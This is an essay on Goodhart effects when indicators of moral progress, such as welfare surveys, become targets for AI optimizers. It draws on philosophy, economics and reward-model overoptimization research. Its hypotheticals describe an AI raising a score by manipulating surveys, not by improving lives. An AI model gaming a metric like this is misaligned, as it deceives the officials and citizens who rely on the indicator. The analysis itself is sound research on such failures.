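# Goodhart effects when indicators of moral progress become optimization targets

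## What moral progress indicators are and when they become targets

Moral progress is a change in beliefs, conduct or institutions that makes a society morally better. It can't be measured directly, so governments and researchers rely on indicators, which are measurable things, such as a welfare score, that they take as signs of it. Suppose a government asks an AI system to raise one such indicator, the average answer to a national life-satisfaction survey. The system might find that untreated depression and insecure housing hold the average down, and recommend clinics and stronger tenancy laws. It might instead find that the unhappiest households are also the hardest to reach, and recommend a cheaper survey procedure that misses more of them. Both plans would raise the average, but only the first would improve lives, and the government couldn't tell from the average alone whether lives had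 improved.

A Goodhart effect, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, occurs when optimizing an indicator weakens or destroys its relation to the improvement it stands for. Let G, the goal, be the moral improvement that people want, and M, the metric, be the indicator's value. In the survey example, G is better lives and M is the average answer. An indicator becomes a target when its value determines what an optimizer does, whether the optimizer is a training procedure, a planning program or a ministry with a budget.

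### What moral progress consists in

A change counts as progress only if the later state of affairs is better overall than the earlier one. Musschenga and Meynen (2017), in *Moral Progress*, add a causal condition. In their example, an architect who alters a drawing at random and happens to end up with a better house has made no progress in designing it. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, reserve "moral progress in the robust sense" for changes that exercise or improve people's moral capacities. The fall in European homicide rates, about fiftyfold in five and a half centuries, may not qualify. If its main causes were states that punished killers and markets that rewarded peaceful dealing, it was an improvement from a moral point of view, but it didn't require people's moral reasoning or feelings about killing to improve. Buchanan and Powell also accept a weaker sense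 of moral progress, which includes changes made out of self-interest. The emperor Caracalla's edict of 212, which extended Roman citizenship to free men across Rome's territories and may have been a ploy to get more taxes and recruits, qualifies in that weaker sense. A natural die-off of germs qualifies in neither sense, even if it saves many lives.

Most indicators cannot distinguish between these cases. Conscience and fear of the police can produce the same homicide rate. An AI could therefore reach a homicide target by adjusting incentives without changing anyone's moral capacities. Whether that is a failure depends on which sense of progress its users had in mind.

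The larger dispute is over what makes the later state better. One answer is more well-being, or less suffering. Utilitarians hold this view outright, and the philosopher Ruth Macklin's "principle of humaneness", which Musschenga and Meynen reproduce, is similar: a society is morally higher the less human pain and suffering its laws, customs and institutions tolerate. Other philosophers look at which beings are granted moral standing, meaning that their interests count morally in their own right. In Peter Singer's image of the expanding circle, concern begins with one's own family or tribe and widens to nations, to all humans and perhaps to other animals. Musschenga and Meynen call this a formal criterion and say its great advantage is that it is easy to apply, since people need only observe that the circle has grown. A criterion this easy to apply is also tempting to automate.

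Another conception defines moral progress as improvement in institutions and conduct. Buchanan and Powell start from cases such as the abolition of slavery, the spread of the rule of law and the equal rights of women, and they count better compliance with valid moral norms as one type of progress. In *Moral Teleology*, the philosopher Hanno Sauer describes the cumulative improvement of our "normative infrastructure", with institutions that store and transmit what earlier generations worked out.

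The remaining conception starts from reflective judgment, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* describes two different uses of it. Philip Kitcher imagines an ideal conversation in which everyone affected by a practice discusses it with full information and mutual sympathy; the justified solution is the one they would all endorse. Michael Huemer argues from history that torture, slavery, war, colonialism and capital punishment have declined sharply, and that the best explanation for such a coherent shift towards liberal values is that those values are true. Critics reply that people still sharply dispute these values.

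Whether a society has made moral progress can depend on which of these conceptions is used. In Western countries, for example, the moral circle has widened in people's beliefs but not in their conduct. Many people now accept that animals have moral status and find factory farming hard to justify, but most still eat its products.

### Evidence of progress and progress itself

An indicator can be evidence of moral progress without being any part of it. *A Working Definition of Moral Progress* (Evans, 2017) explains this with a comparison from the philosophy of mind. Physicalists think pain may be nothing more than a state of the nervous system, and dualists deny it. Both agree that certain neural states reliably accompany pain in the actual world, so both can trust an anaesthetist. Similarly, people who disagree about what moral progress is might agree on what usually accompanies it.

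If M constituted G, raising M by any means would raise G, and no Goodhart effect could arise. When M is only evidence of G, the inference from a high score to a better society depends on how high scores usually come about. If an optimizer finds an unusual way to produce a high score, the inference loses its support, even if it was sound the year before.

Utilitarians hold that more happiness just is moral progress, but even for them a happiness score is only an indicator, because it records answers to a questionnaire. A survey procedure that misses unhappy households can raise the score without making anyone happier. For anyone who is not a utilitarian, happiness itself can also differ from moral improvement. Opinion polls have a similar limit as indicators of agreement. On Kitcher's view, what people would endorse in an ideal conversation settles which solution is justified. A poll measures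 what people endorse in ordinary conditions, often with poor information and little sympathy, so it is at best evidence of how the ideal conversation would go.

Indicators of moral progress fall roughly into four families, one for each conception.

| Family | What people measure | The conception behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare scores | Reported life satisfaction, emotions, health, schooling, living standards | More well-being, less suffering |
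| Inclusion counts | How many groups or kinds of being a law, policy or text treats as having moral standing | Wider moral standing |
| Formal rights criteria | Whether a constitution, statute or treaty grants a right, and to whom | Better institutions and conduct |
| Agreement measures | How many people, or how many opposed groups, endorse a judgment | Convergence of reflective judgment |

Some measures fit more than one family. Dale Jamieson's index of moral progress, which Musschenga and Meynen quote, covers an end to war and slavery, less poverty and class privilege, more liberty, more power for marginalized groups, and respect for animals and the natural world. Jamieson concedes that the index is hard to defend against the charge of ethnocentrism. This problem arises before any optimization, since a badly chosen indicator will mislead people even when they measure it honestly and accurately.

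Welfare scores have the longest record of measurement. The Satisfaction with Life Scale asks people to rate five statements about their lives on a seven-point scale. The Cantril Ladder asks them to place themselves between 0, the worst possible life for them, and 10, the best. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines health and longevity, access to knowledge, and a decent standard of living, but excludes feelings. Evans prefers measures that combine feelings with other aspects of welfare, such as a dashboard from the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, whose nine components range from positive feelings to supportive relationships and trust.

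### Evans's case for population welfare

Evans gives the clearest defence of using an indicator at all. He sees little hope that ethical theories will agree on a definition of moral progress. A consequentialist may see progress in a wider distribution of good things, a deontologist in people who fulfil their duties more reliably, and a virtue theorist in better characters. But he argues that nobody needs a shared definition for practical purposes. It is enough to find a "proxy property", something that reliably accompanies moral progress in the actual world and that most theories can accept as a sign of it. He proposes a lasting rise in a population's mean welfare, according to the best measures that combine several criteria.

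People could become happier without becoming better, or by becoming worse. Evans answers this worry with psychological evidence. People with high well-being tend to be more trusting, more generous and more willing to volunteer, and some of this evidence comes from experiments that raised people's well-being, not just from surveys. Across countries, happier populations report more trust, more volunteering, more support for democracy, and less intolerance of immigrants and other racial groups. They also have fewer human rights violations, less corruption, more social equality, more political freedom and better access to education.

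Evans's explanation is that lasting changes in a population's welfare mostly follow from political, economic and social arrangements, such as safety nets, the distribution of income and the stability of government. Rising welfare is therefore usually a result of better arrangements, which adherents of many ethical theories have their own reasons to approve of. Aristotelians can welcome people flourishing and acting well, and followers of W. D. Ross, who counted beneficence among our duties, can welcome people helping one another more. Kantians are harder to accommodate, because Kant denied that happiness gives an action its moral worth. Evans replies that Kant also judged institutions and plainly thought a world without standing armies would be better, so a Kantian can accept rising welfare as a sign of institutions that respect persons. He names ethical egoists, strict libertarians and advocates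 of voluntary human extinction as likely dissenters.

"A correlation is not an identity," Evans writes, and the average would also rise if a disease wiped out the frail or if somebody killed all the unhappy people. Moral progress can also occur without a rise in happiness. Race and gender equality in the United States improved over several decades in which happiness, by some measures, stayed flat. Evans also considers objections about gains confined to the rich and about happiness drugs, and thinks his correlation survives them.

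This holds up fairly well as a claim about evidence. It is weaker as a basis for optimizing the score, because most of the population-level findings are correlations between countries, and Evans himself says he can only speculate about the direction of causality. He nonetheless concludes that, since happier countries have certain institutions, promoting those institutions is a reliable way to promote moral progress. He may well be right about the institutions, but this doesn't show that other ways of raising the score would also promote moral progress, and an AI instructed to raise the score has no reason of its own to do so through institutions.

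### What Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell said

Central banks had the same problem in the 1970s. In his retrospective *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that they began targeting the quantity of money early in the decade to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far shown the steadiest relation to national income, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 explain part of this, but the breakdown seemed worst in the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

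At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a humorous throwaway line, based on what he calls limited empirical observation. He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, a more developed argument by the economist Robert Lucas, which holds that people change their behaviour when the authorities change the rules. Goodhart thinks his own version is more general in one respect, because it also covers the authorities. They want to show that they have met their targets, so when they notice that the people they regulate are manipulating the figures, they may ignore it.

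A regularity that collapses in this way may still have been real. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that the law concerns genuine relationships that depend heavily on the institutions in place while the data accumulate. This dependence matters for Evans's proposal because his correlations come from societies where, by his own account, welfare rose mostly through better institutions. The correlations could be sound for those societies and fail in one where an AI is looking for the easiest way to move the average.

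The popular version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in a glossary for open scholarship, the context was examination performance. Once everyone expects students to reach a certain grade, the grade is less useful for telling them apart. Strathern's version is easier to remember than Goodhart's but makes a stronger claim. It drops his "tend to" and is about the usefulness of one measure rather than a relation between two quantities.

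Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to falsify it becomes, and the more likely its use is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The indicator becomes less accurate, and the process it measures gets worse. In an experiment in Texarkana, contractors taught disadvantaged children for pay that depended on the gains in the children's test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, so the scores no longer showed what the children knew, and the teaching itself got worse. For moral indicators, damage to the process is more serious than the loss of accuracy. A society that bases decisions on a corrupted welfare or rights measure loses information, and it may also treat people worse than if nobody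 had set a target.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note that Campbell arguably stated the idea first, and that later writers have used Goodhart's phrase so broadly that its meaning is perhaps ambiguous. None of the three formulations specifies how much pressure is too much or how the relation fails. It can fail in more than one way, and *New paper* (2018), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation, counts at least four phenomena under the same name.

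### Four ways an indicator becomes an AI's target

An indicator is a target if the optimizer would have acted differently had the number been different, so publishing a number is not enough to make it a target. By this test, an indicator can become an AI's target in four ways, some of which involve no decision that anyone would call setting a target.

An indicator becomes a target most directly when it is used as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a procedure scores a model's outputs and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, a learned model that predicts how human raters would judge an output. If the raters have instructions to favour answers that recognise the interests of excluded groups, training indirectly optimizes for a kind of inclusion measure. The developer can delete the reward model once training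 ends, but whatever habits it rewarded remain in the trained model's parameters.

A filter uses the score to choose among candidates without changing any parameters. A ministry might have an AI draft fifty versions of a housing policy and keep the one with the highest predicted life satisfaction, or a developer might train several versions of a model and release the one that does best on a test of moral judgment. That test is a target even if the developer sincerely calls it an evaluation, because the developer uses the score to choose which version to release. The optimization pressure grows with the number of candidates and with every round of retraining and retesting.

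In the survey example that opened this section, the indicator is a planning objective. The system receives the goal as an instruction, predicts the value of M that would follow from each available course of action, and pursues the one with the highest prediction. How much can go wrong depends largely on what the system can control. A planner that can only move money between clinics has few ways to raise the average without treating somebody. If the same planner also controls the survey contract, or what respondents read in the weeks before the interview, it can choose plans that change only the answers.

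An indicator can also influence an AI's work through an institution that the AI advises. Suppose a ministry's funding depends on its place in a welfare ranking, and the ministry consults a general-purpose assistant trained only to be useful. Officials try the assistant's suggestions, keep those that raise the ministry's rank, and ask for more like them. An auditor who inspected the assistant's training would find no welfare score, even though the ranking determines which of its suggestions take effect. The conditions for this already exist. Evans reports that Britain and Australia include welfare measures in their national assessments, and that the World Health Organization and the United Nations rely on them to compare countries. Goodhart's remark about the authorities applies here, because the officials who could notice that a suggestion raises the ministry's rank without improving welfare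 are the ones who need the rank to rise.

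## How selecting by an imperfect indicator goes wrong

An indicator can mislead an optimizer even when the optimizer only chooses among options. In the earlier example, a ministry has an AI draft housing policies and keeps the one with the highest predicted life satisfaction. Nobody tampers with a survey, and no policy takes effect until the ministry has chosen. But every prediction contains some error, so a policy can rank first because it would do a lot of good or because the AI has overestimated it.

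### Choosing the luckiest error

The simplest model of this effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart, is M = G + error. Suppose the AI drafts 1,000 policies. Their real moral benefits, G, follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The errors are independent of G and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 0.25, so a typical error is half as large as a typical difference in real benefit. Across all 1,000 policies, M and G have a correlation of 0.89, which is probably higher than the correlation between most social indicators and what they stand for.

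M has a variance of 1.25, and the largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning policy has an M of about 3.6. Its expected G is M multiplied by G's share of the variance in M, a rule that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove for normal variables in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. That share is 1/1.25, or 0.8, which gives an expected G of about 2.9 and an expected error of about 0.7. The errors average zero over all 1,000 policies, but the winner's error is positive on average because a positive error makes the ministry more likely to choose a policy.

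The winning policy's expected G is lower than its M, but selecting by M still helps. A policy picked at random has an expected G of 0, and a ministry that could observe G directly would have got 3.2, so selecting by M loses only about a tenth of the available benefit. Drafting more policies raises the winner's expected G further. With a million candidates, the winner has an M of about 5.4 and an expected G of about 4.4, though the gap between the two widens from 0.7 to 1.1.

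The score does become a poor guide among the top 1% of the 1,000 policies, where the correlation between M and G is only about 0.53. These policies differ little in M, and errors account for much of the difference. Officials who know the variances can multiply every score by 0.8 to correct their estimates of the benefit, but this doesn't change the ranking or the choice. Adjusting the scores would change the ranking only if they knew that the AI's predictions were noisier for some kinds of policy than for others. Manheim and Garrabrant are right that regressional Goodhart can't be avoided with any inexact metric, but it is fairly harmless when the errors are like these.

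### Errors with heavy tails

Very large values practically never occur in a normal distribution, which has thin tails, but they are much less rare in a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law. Suppose one of the 1,000 policies gets ten extra points on M for a reason unrelated to G. Perhaps it puts landlords in charge of collecting the questionnaires, and the AI correctly predicts that tenants will write what they think a landlord wants to read. This policy has an M of about 10 and is practically certain to win. Its expected G is 0, the same as for a policy drawn at random, so the ministry gains nothing from its search. Yet the correlation between M and G across the pool only drops from 0.89 to 0.86, so a ministry that validated its indicator by checking the correlation would barely notice.

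A moral indicator has heavy-tailed error when a rare policy scores far above the other candidates for the wrong reason. A life-satisfaction scale that stops at 10 limits the size of errors, but if the real effects of policies differ by only hundredths of a point, a policy that shifts everyone's answers by one point without improving their lives is still far out in the tail.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove general results of this kind. They select the top fraction of candidates by M and work out what happens to G as that fraction shrinks towards zero. If G and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between M and G among the selected candidates falls to zero, but extremely slowly. If G lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, the expected G rises at first, then falls, and ends at the average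 that the ministry would have got without selecting. On the way, the correlation between M and G among the selected candidates becomes negative.

The negative correlation arises because, under a power law, errors that exceed a threshold do so by an average amount proportional to that threshold. A policy with a low G needs a larger error to reach the passing score m, so if it passes, it tends to overshoot by more. If the error density falls off as x to the power −β, a passing policy with benefit g has an expected score of m + (m − g)/(β − 2), which is higher when g is lower. As m grows further, differences in g become negligible compared with the error needed to pass, so good and bad policies pass about equally often and the average benefit among those that pass returns to its starting value.

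When both quantities follow power laws and G has the thicker tail, however, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that M remains an excellent guide even under extreme selection. A reform as valuable as the abolition of slavery could then outscore the frauds. The outcome therefore depends on whether, among the policies an AI can find, enormous real improvements are rarer than enormous mistakes.

For a bounded goal with a heavy-tailed error, they suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If the correlation between M and G is 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates may be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The correlation of 0.89 in the housing example would justify discarding only about half the policies. These numbers come from particular distributions, so they are only a rough guide to other cases, but correlations between social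 indicators and the things they stand for are seldom near 0.99.

Heavy-tailed error that is independent of G wastes the ministry's effort without making the expected outcome worse than a random choice. The expected outcome can be worse than random only if the error depends on G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the tail of the error gets thicker as G gets worse. Expected G then falls without limit as selection tightens, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of G. Something similar could happen with reported satisfaction under repressive governments. If people are most afraid to complain where they are treated worst, repression will account for a disproportionate share of the near-unanimous contentment found by a search for high scores.

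El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose users gradually come to prefer whatever it has already shown them. The measure of user satisfaction differed from the true goal only in underestimating this effect, and the two had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 versions of the algorithm. The version that did best on the measure scored 986 on the true goal, while the best version on the true goal scored 56,539. They call the simulation suggestive but not compelling, which seems right for a model with one adjustable setting.

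In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the error is independent of G and sort the possible outcomes by what happens to G.

| Outcome | What happens as selection by M tightens | A case that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | M stays positively correlated with G, and G approaches its maximum | G has a heavy tail and the independent error a light one |
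| Benign | The correlation fades, but G still approaches its maximum | G and the error are both normal, and G varies more |
| Weak | Expected G stays below some level short of its maximum | G has a light tail and the independent error a heavy one |
| Strong | Expected G falls to its minimum | The error has a heavy tail and is largest where G is lowest |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" for any negative correlation among the top scorers. A policy search that ends at the unselected average is therefore strong in their sense but only weak in this one. The housing example with normal errors is benign, and the version with the landlords is weak.

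How the error depends on G can matter more than how heavy its tail is. In the strong case that Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse, G falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because of the way they tie large errors to low values of G. Selecting for higher M can lower G even when both G and the error are normally distributed. Suppose G has variance 1, the error has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5, so that the indicator overrates bad policies much more than good ones. Expected G then falls by a quarter of a point for every point gained in M.

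Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that a government could not find out which case it is in before it starts selecting. They reason that nobody can write G down, so nobody can examine the distribution of M − G or locate in advance the point at which further optimization becomes harmful. They infer that the strong case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems. Their claim that the case can't be known in advance is convincing, since extreme errors are by definition mostly absent from ordinary data. But not knowing how thick a tail is gives no reason to think it is thick. For a moral indicator, a better reason to expect a thick tail is that people can name easy ways to raise the score a great deal, as they can with surveys.

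### Leaving the range of past experience

Extremal Goodhart arises when very high values of M occur under conditions where the old relation between M and G no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen.

A fitted relation can fail outside the observed region for two reasons. The first is that the model is too simple. A curve can look like a straight line over a short stretch because the terms that bend it are small there, and an optimizer that follows the line will move to where those terms are large. The second is a change of regime, in which the fitted relation is correct for the observed region but a different process operates beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give examples involving wind. An instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, and the relation between wind speed and height changes above the atmospheric boundary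 layer, however well someone has learned it below.

Both apply to the cross-country correlations between welfare and just institutions on which Evans relies. The governments in his data wanted happier citizens, among many other things, but none had a system searching thousands of policies for the highest average life satisfaction. A ministry might fit a straight line to these countries' data and conclude that each additional point of life satisfaction brings more trust and fewer rights violations. That may be accurate for the averages that countries have reached. Above them, further gains might come mainly from shielding people from bad news or discouraging them from comparing their lives with others', and the line would no longer fit. More data would help only if it came from countries with averages that high.

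The link between how people live and how they answer surveys could change even when average answers are quite ordinary. In the observed countries, how people lived largely determined their answers, partly because nobody could influence millions of answers individually. An AI system that talks to many of the respondents every day could. Once it does, a different process produces the answers, and no amount of earlier data would have revealed what that process would do.

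To detect a bend in the relation, analysts can check whether it already weakens among the highest-scoring countries. To detect a change of regime, they have to ask why the relation held and whether that reason still applies.

### Values that the metric leaves out

An indicator can track everything it covers with perfect accuracy and still be incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by a list of attributes that people care about, each with a lowest possible value. True utility, which corresponds to G, rises with every attribute, but the metric rises only with the attributes it includes. All the attributes draw on one limited budget, so at some point more of one means less of another. The optimizer, constrained only by this budget, keeps changing the world until the metric is as high as possible.

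Under these assumptions, if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly without affecting the metric and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the metric includes. That would raise the metric, so the process can't have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the metric. Optimizing that metric raises total utility for a while and then lowers it. The same arithmetic applies to a national programme. Suppose its attributes are reported satisfaction, living standards, freedom to dissent and the protection of minorities. G is their sum, none can go below 0, and the budget limits the sum of their squares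 to 100. The country begins with 4.5 of each, so G is 18. An AI whose metric covers only satisfaction and living standards first uses the spare resources to raise both to about 5.5, and G rises to 19.9. After that, it can raise the metric only by reducing freedom and protection. It ends with about 7.1 each of satisfaction and living standards and none of the other two. The metric has then risen from 9 to 14.1, while G has fallen to 14.1.

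They also prove the stronger result that, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough, G eventually falls below any given level if and only if a condition called compactness holds. Roughly, compactness means that it is impossible to keep trading one attribute for another forever while staying within the budget and keeping utility above a fixed level.

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the loss may stop early, when an attribute reaches its minimum. If the country in the example begins with only 3 of each attribute, G rises from 12 to 14.1, so optimizing the crude metric leaves the country better off, though far short of the possible 20. Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. There may well be a limit to how bad things can get, and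 optimizing a bad metric can do harm long before things reach that limit.

Neth replaces compactness with a condition he calls Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and that every feasible state in which this attribute is at its minimum is worse than today. When this condition holds, fully optimizing the metric leaves people worse off than they began. The country that starts with 4.5 of each attribute meets the condition, because the highest total it can reach with no protection of minorities is 17.3, less than its starting total of 18. The country that starts with 3 of each doesn't meet it.

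The original argument's result about omitted attributes still holds, and Neth reproduces its proof, but the prediction of unlimited harm does not hold in general. The narrower claim that replaces it covers societies that already have something valuable the indicator omits, if no measured gain could make up for losing it completely. Most reasonably decent societies fit that description, if only because they protect people from enslavement and arbitrary killing. A country where the omitted goods are already close to their minimum might gain from even a crude welfare target.

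These results concern where optimization ends, not how quickly it gets there, as Neth acknowledges, so a weak or brief effort may stop while G is still rising. For moral indicators, the most questionable assumption is that all attributes compete. If protecting minorities makes people more satisfied, an AI that maximizes satisfaction will keep the protections. Evans's correlations suggest that many good things do go together. But the AI would keep the protections only as long as doing so took fewer resources than other ways of getting a high score, and the model describes what happens once that is no longer true.

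### Overoptimization curves in language models

Nobody has measured how a society's G responds when an AI maximizes a moral indicator. Researchers can run a comparable experiment with language models, because they can choose what counts as G. Gao and colleagues, who made the first careful measurements, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller models, either by picking the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning.

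Gao and colleagues measured optimization pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimized model's answer probabilities have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n selection it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 candidates, as the ministry did, corresponds to about 5.9. They found that the gold score followed d(α − βd) under best-of-n selection and d(α − β ln d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the divergence, α sets how fast the score improves at the start, and β sets how fast the improvement wears off. Under best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. They chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they later tested it up to 60,000.

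The decline after the peak rules out the mildest explanation, in which G is normally distributed and the errors are either normally distributed or confined to a small range. Under those conditions, expected G rises whenever M rises, as in the original housing example. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that either the errors had some other distribution or a further kind of Goodhart effect was involved.

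Later measurements found the same problem in *direct alignment* methods, which train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with half the typical error of a simple quadratic curve. The paper uses GPT-4's judgments of the answers in place of the gold score.

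Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, answers are independent draws from a normal distribution and the optimizer chooses among them using noisy comparisons, which closely resembles the choice among 1,000 policies. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of K, the permitted KL divergence, or of ln D, where D is the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. To test the dependence on data, they used a 70-billion-parameter model to supply the gold score and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the square root of ln D explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while a straight line in D explained only 57.1%. Plain ln D explained 99.0%,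 so the exact shape remains uncertain, but the returns to additional comparisons clearly diminish steeply.

Their theory implies that K should grow in step with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Under best-of-n selection, K is close to ln n − 1, so the number of candidates can safely grow roughly in proportion to the data. A ministry whose AI has learned from a thousand human judgments should therefore search far fewer policies than one whose AI has learned from a million. Searching more policies than the data supports would not raise G further and could lower it.

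For moral indicators, even this is probably too optimistic. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues, the training labels came from G itself. Aouad and colleagues added enough random noise to change about a third of the labels, and the pattern persisted, but random mistakes tend to cancel out as data accumulate. If human raters share a blind spot, for instance about the interests of animals, collecting more of their judgments will not remove it. Aouad and colleagues list tests with real human preferences as future work.

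### Whether divergence requires an agreed goal

Every argument so far has referred to G, but people disagree about what G is. A sceptic can therefore object that "M has diverged from G" has no definite meaning until someone settles what moral progress is. Maier and colleagues add to the difficulty by pointing out that individuals, let alone whole societies, rarely have preferences coherent enough for a utility function to represent.

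But we can show that M and G diverge by comparing two situations, without a complete account of G, and rival theories agree on many such comparisons. Under the policy that puts landlords in charge of the questionnaires, reported satisfaction rises, but no tenant lives better, no being gains moral standing, no institution treats people more justly, and nobody has thought harder about a moral question. On each of the main conceptions of moral progress, M has risen without any rise in G. If tenants also become afraid to say what they think, G falls on several of these conceptions and rises on none.

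Neth's condition, Actual Balance, requires only an ordering of situations from worse to better, and the ordering may leave some pairs unranked. People who disagree about how much happiness freedom is worth can still agree that a society with no protection against enslavement is worse than the present one, however satisfied its members say they are.

The quantitative results apply less well to moral indicators. Saying that the winning policy has an expected G of 2.9, or that G has a thinner tail than the error, requires a numerical scale for moral improvement, and theories that rank situations identically can use different scales. Stretching the upper end of the scale can turn a thin tail into a thick one, so two people who agree about which policies are better might disagree about whether a Goodhart effect is weak or benign. The mathematics is a good guide to how an indicator can fail, but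 we can't use it to calculate how badly a particular moral indicator will fail.

Some changes are also disputed. If a paternalistic policy makes people happier but less free, a utilitarian may call it progress and a Kantian may call it decline, so nobody can call it a Goodhart effect without taking a side. Counting only the clear cases therefore gives a minimum number of divergences, and contested cases could add to it. Someone who rejects even the clear cases because they think no situation is morally better than any other has no use for the indicator either, since there would be no moral improvement for it to indicate.

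## How acting on an indicator breaks it

An optimizer that only chooses among options does not change what causes its indicator, M. Once it changes the world to raise M, it can also change why M and G went together. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart.

Suppose a country surveys its 100 districts every year and asks people how far they trust their neighbours and the officials they deal with. Where institutions such as courts and police are fair, officials treat people justly, which is the goal here. Fair institutions also make people more secure, and secure people report more trust:

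just treatment (G) ← fair institutions → security → reported trust (M)

Suppose the fairness of institutions is normally distributed across districts with a variance of 1, and each arrow passes on its cause's value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a variance of 0.25. M and G then have a correlation of 0.73.

A charity that wants to study a well-run district can use the survey to choose one. For every point by which a district's trust exceeds the national average, its expected G is two-thirds of a point above average, and choosing the district doesn't change any of the arrows. A government that wants to raise a district's trust by a point can't count on gaining those two-thirds. Depending on where it acts, it may get a full point of just treatment or none. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of umbrellas, which are a good sign of rain even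 though carrying one doesn't make it rain.

If the charity had the diagram wrong, its choice would be subject only to the regressional and extremal effects already described. But a government can have the diagram right and still break the relation. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a regulator uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind.

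The housing ministry in the earlier example selected a policy by its score, but each policy was also an intervention. Putting landlords in charge of the questionnaires raised M by a path that bypassed G, which looked like an error in the score.

### Three places to intervene

In the diagrams below, bold type marks what the government changes, and a cross replaces an arrow that no longer operates. The government can act on the shared cause of M and G:

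just treatment (G) ← **fair institutions** → security → reported trust (M)

The government trains judges, dismisses corrupt officers and pays for legal aid until institutions in every district are equally fair, at two points above the old average. Just treatment and reported trust both rise by two points on average, so the target has worked. But because the districts no longer differ in fairness, the remaining differences in trust come entirely from the error terms, and the correlation between M and G falls from 0.73 to zero. If the government then sends its inspectors to the districts with the lowest trust, they will do no better than if they had picked districts at random. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that such an intervention needn't make the outcome worse. But the indicator no longer tracks the goal afterwards, so pushing it further may achieve little or do harm.

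The government can also act on an intermediary, a variable that lies between the two:

just treatment (G) ← fair institutions ✕ **security** → reported trust (M)

The government puts cameras in every street and soldiers on every corner, which keeps security two points above the old average, however good or bad the local courts are. Trust rises by two points, but just treatment stays the same, or falls if the soldiers abuse people. Manheim and Garrabrant draw this case with the goal at the start of the chain, but the result is the same. Once security no longer depends on the courts, trust carries no information about how officials behave. Someone who values security for its own sake may still call the change an improvement, though not one in just treatment.

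The problem is harder to detect if the patrols raise security by two points in every district. The correlation across districts then stays at exactly 0.73, so an auditor who compares districts within a single year will conclude that the indicator still works. It does still work for comparing districts, but the national rise of two points reflects no change in just treatment. A correlation between places is therefore weak evidence that the indicator tracks moral progress, which is a change over time.

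Finally, the government can set the metric directly:

just treatment (G) ← fair institutions → security ✕ **reported trust (M)**

An agency running a trust survey might drop neighbourhoods that fear the police from the sample, or tell interviewers to record hesitant answers as trusting ones. This changes neither how justly people are treated nor how secure they are. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who changes students' grades. If the teacher changes only some of them, the grades become less informative but not useless.

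The three interventions also differ in difficulty. Reforming the courts takes years and makes enemies, a government can deploy patrols in months, and somebody can rewrite the interviewers' instructions in an afternoon. In this example, the closer an intervention is to M, the easier it is and the less it does for G. An optimizer that considers only M and difficulty will therefore start by rewriting the instructions, which does the least for G.

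### Agents with aims of their own

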